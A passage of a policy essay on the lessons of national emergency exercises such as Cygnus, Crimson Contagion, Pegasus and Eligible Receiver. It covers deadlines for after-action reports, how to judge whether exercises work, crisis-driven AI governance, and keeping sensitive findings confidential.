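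The inquiry concluded that the UK would have been better prepared in 2020 if it had heeded these lessons. More than sixteen years had passed since Shipshape, long enough for many participants to change jobs or retire. Repeating the exercise every few years would at least have shown their successors which problems remained.

The United States had much less time to act on the findings of Crimson Contagion, an exercise that the Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, states and hospitals responded to a fictional influenza virus that travellers had brought from China. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and they ran into shortages of money and medical supplies. The department had a draft after-action report in October, about three months before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. Even an efficient government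 could have fixed little in that time, so Crimson Contagion is weaker evidence than Cygnus that institutions ignore what exercises find. The United States has also had no independent national inquiry like Britain's to establish which failures better follow-up could have prevented.

### A deadline for the report

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposes changes that would make the lessons of exercises harder to forget. The responsible government would publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and, within six months, an action plan that sets out specific steps and names the organisation responsible for each. The reports and plans would go into one online archive for everyone involved in emergency planning. The Inquiry also recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness.

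These are good rules, and the archive is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The action plans would be stronger if each step also had a deadline, as HSEEP requires, and if the next exercise had to test the fixes from the last one.

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, gave the government a chance to do better. Parallel Parliament (2025), which reproduces parliamentary records, lists three main exercise days, the last on 30 October. Thousands of people took part, responding to an invented enterovirus rather than influenza. The UK Government drew on early findings for its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published in March 2026 to replace the 2011 strategy. That was much faster than after Cygnus. But the government had already promised a new strategy in its response to the inquiry, so Pegasus may have improved the strategy without being the reason it was written.

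The full report is due in winter 2026, at least 13 months after the third exercise day. A minister quoted in Parallel Parliament (2026) said that a final phase, on recovery, was planned for the summer, so the government can argue that the three-month period had not begun in October 2025. That is a fair reading of the rule, but local officials who need the lessons about containment will still have waited more than a year for the full findings. The government could have published a separate report on each phase.

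### Confidence, drills and real emergencies

Research on exercises provides little evidence about whether they change institutions. Vykopal and colleagues considered only exercises with an educational purpose, such as training or assessing participants, and the few evaluations they found relied mostly on participants' impressions.

Vykopal and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews from health care. A 2023 review of disaster exercises at academic health institutions concluded that tabletops are the easiest kind to organise, run and evaluate, and that they help assess and improve emergency protocols. A 2019 review of tabletops in nursing education reported that they increased knowledge and revealed gaps in it. Neither conclusion shows that hospitals did better in a real disaster if they had rehearsed.

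Participants' confidence is the easiest result to measure and to misread. Suppose average confidence falls from 4.2 to 3.1 out of 5 after participants discover that the cloud provider's warnings go to the billing department, but in the next drill the warning reaches the distributor in forty minutes instead of three hours. The exercise succeeded, but a manager who looked only at the survey might cancel the series.

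Measured performance is better evidence, but staff may do well in a drill because they know it is coming or have seen a similar scenario. Observers could score both a drill and the next real incident using the method from Vykopal and colleagues' review, then compare the results directly.

Performance in a real emergency matters most and is the hardest to study. Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise are unusually comparable because both tested the same department's defences within a year, but they are only one pair. The calculation for designs A and B implies that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 60% to 30% would take about 80 comparable incidents, half at organisations that had rehearsed. Organisations that choose to rehearse may also be better run in other ways, which would make exercises look more effective than they are.

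### Exercises that the plan can't fail

An exercise can do harm if it convinces people that a bad plan works. Organisers may choose a scenario that suits the plan, or a facilitator may give the players a hint when they get stuck. Managers then report that the organisation has tested its plan, and nobody looks at it again for years.

How much a pass is worth depends on how often a bad plan would also pass. Suppose that half of all plans are sound. A hard exercise passes 90% of sound plans and 30% of bad ones, while an easy exercise passes 99% and 90%. The chance that a plan is sound once it has passed is

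0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%

for the hard exercise, and

0.495 / (0.495 + 0.45) = 52%

for the easy one. Passing the easy exercise therefore tells managers almost nothing, since the chance was 50% before they started. These percentages are invented, but managers can ask the organisers what sort of plan would have failed. If the organisers can't describe one, the pass is worthless.

The objection is right about bad exercises, and it gives organisers a reason to make exercises harder. They can let a red team choose the attack, as in Eligible Receiver, and keep the people who wrote the plan from writing the scenario. They should also record what the exercise left out. Eligible Receiver did not flatter the defenders, but the Marine general complained that it gave his policy staff no chance to coordinate with the rest of the government. Good results in other parts of the exercise would not have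 shown whether that coordination worked.

A varied set of scenarios also helps. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the government's reliance on single "reasonable worst-case" scenarios when it assessed risks.

### Waiting for a crisis

Another objection is that exercises can't produce the political will for major reform. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. The obstacles are that the United States and China put national advantage first, international bodies have little enforcement power, and companies hold most of the information. A crisis can temporarily weaken these obstacles by making the consequences of inaction too severe. The paper compares three such crises.

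| Crisis | What existed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers and demanded a ransom | A new national cyber centre in the UK, but no international body with jurisdiction | More centralised crisis response in the UK, but little new international governance |
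| COVID-19 | A World Health Organization with no means of enforcement | Little or no durable international system for similar threats |

The cases suggest that crises sometimes bring reform, but not reliably. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet it changed international arrangements less than the financial crisis did. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the difference to four conditions that make reform more likely: people agree on what happened, the harm falls on all major powers, experts in the field have authority, and institutions already exist to carry out the decisions. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet the first two, for instance if the United States and China each blamed the other's model.

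Three cases can't show how often crises lead to reform, and the paper has no comparable set of periods without a crisis. It also contains an example that suggests reform can happen without one. Negotiators had fully drafted limits on certain greenhouse gases years before governments agreed to them in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The paper attributes the agreement to political alignment and mentions no disaster that forced it.

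The argument still seems largely right about binding global rules. The 2026 incidents led to new procedures at OpenAI and a voluntary accord in the United States, but no binding international agreement. But many fixes to a hand-off are much smaller. A cloud provider can replace a billing address without asking the Chinese government, and two companies can agree over a few meetings on who may shut down a model.

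Exercises can also prepare the reforms that a crisis makes possible. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend both scenario exercises and draft agreements that governments can adopt quickly. Smaller preparations matter too. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An exercise could have tested how that advice reached trusts, which would have required no change in world politics. A rule drafted after the exercise would have been ready when ministers suddenly wanted one.

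### Who gets to read the findings

A good after-action report is also useful to an attacker. If it records that nobody at a developer reads warnings between Friday evening and Monday morning, a thief who reads it will know when to attempt a theft. Keeping the report secret protects the organisation until it fixes the problem, but also keeps others with the same problem from learning about it.

Institutions can learn from an exercise while keeping its findings secret from outsiders, provided that everyone who has to act on the findings receives them. After the American exercise Eligible Receiver, the military kept the details from the public but passed most of the vulnerabilities to the people who could fix them within weeks. According to the account the inquiry heard, the lessons of the British exercise Cygnus did not reach local government at all.

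The military then kept records of the exercise secret for much longer than the weaknesses could plausibly have mattered. The former head of the red team had to use freedom of information requests to get documents about the exercise, and about half of the 26 pages of after-action slides are still blacked out. The final observation report became public only with the National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021), more than 23 years after the exercise. One participant had hoped to use it as a case study of how vulnerable the country's networks were, but by 2021 it was mainly of interest to historians.

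The inquiry's recommendation on publishing reports allows a reasonable exception for national security, but a government could use it to hide embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. One safeguard would be to let an independent body decide which findings stay secret, and to set a time limit on the secrecy of each. For example, a wrong phone number could stay secret until it is corrected, or for three months at most, so that nobody could prolong the secrecy by delaying the correction.

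Some AI findings need to stay confidential for longer. If an exercise reveals a way around the safeguards of an open-weight model, the method may stay useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs a copy. A finding that the developer took two days to warn cloud providers would be much safer to publish. Organisers could put technical and coordination findings in separate reports from the start, so that the coordination findings can be published without waiting for the technical ones.
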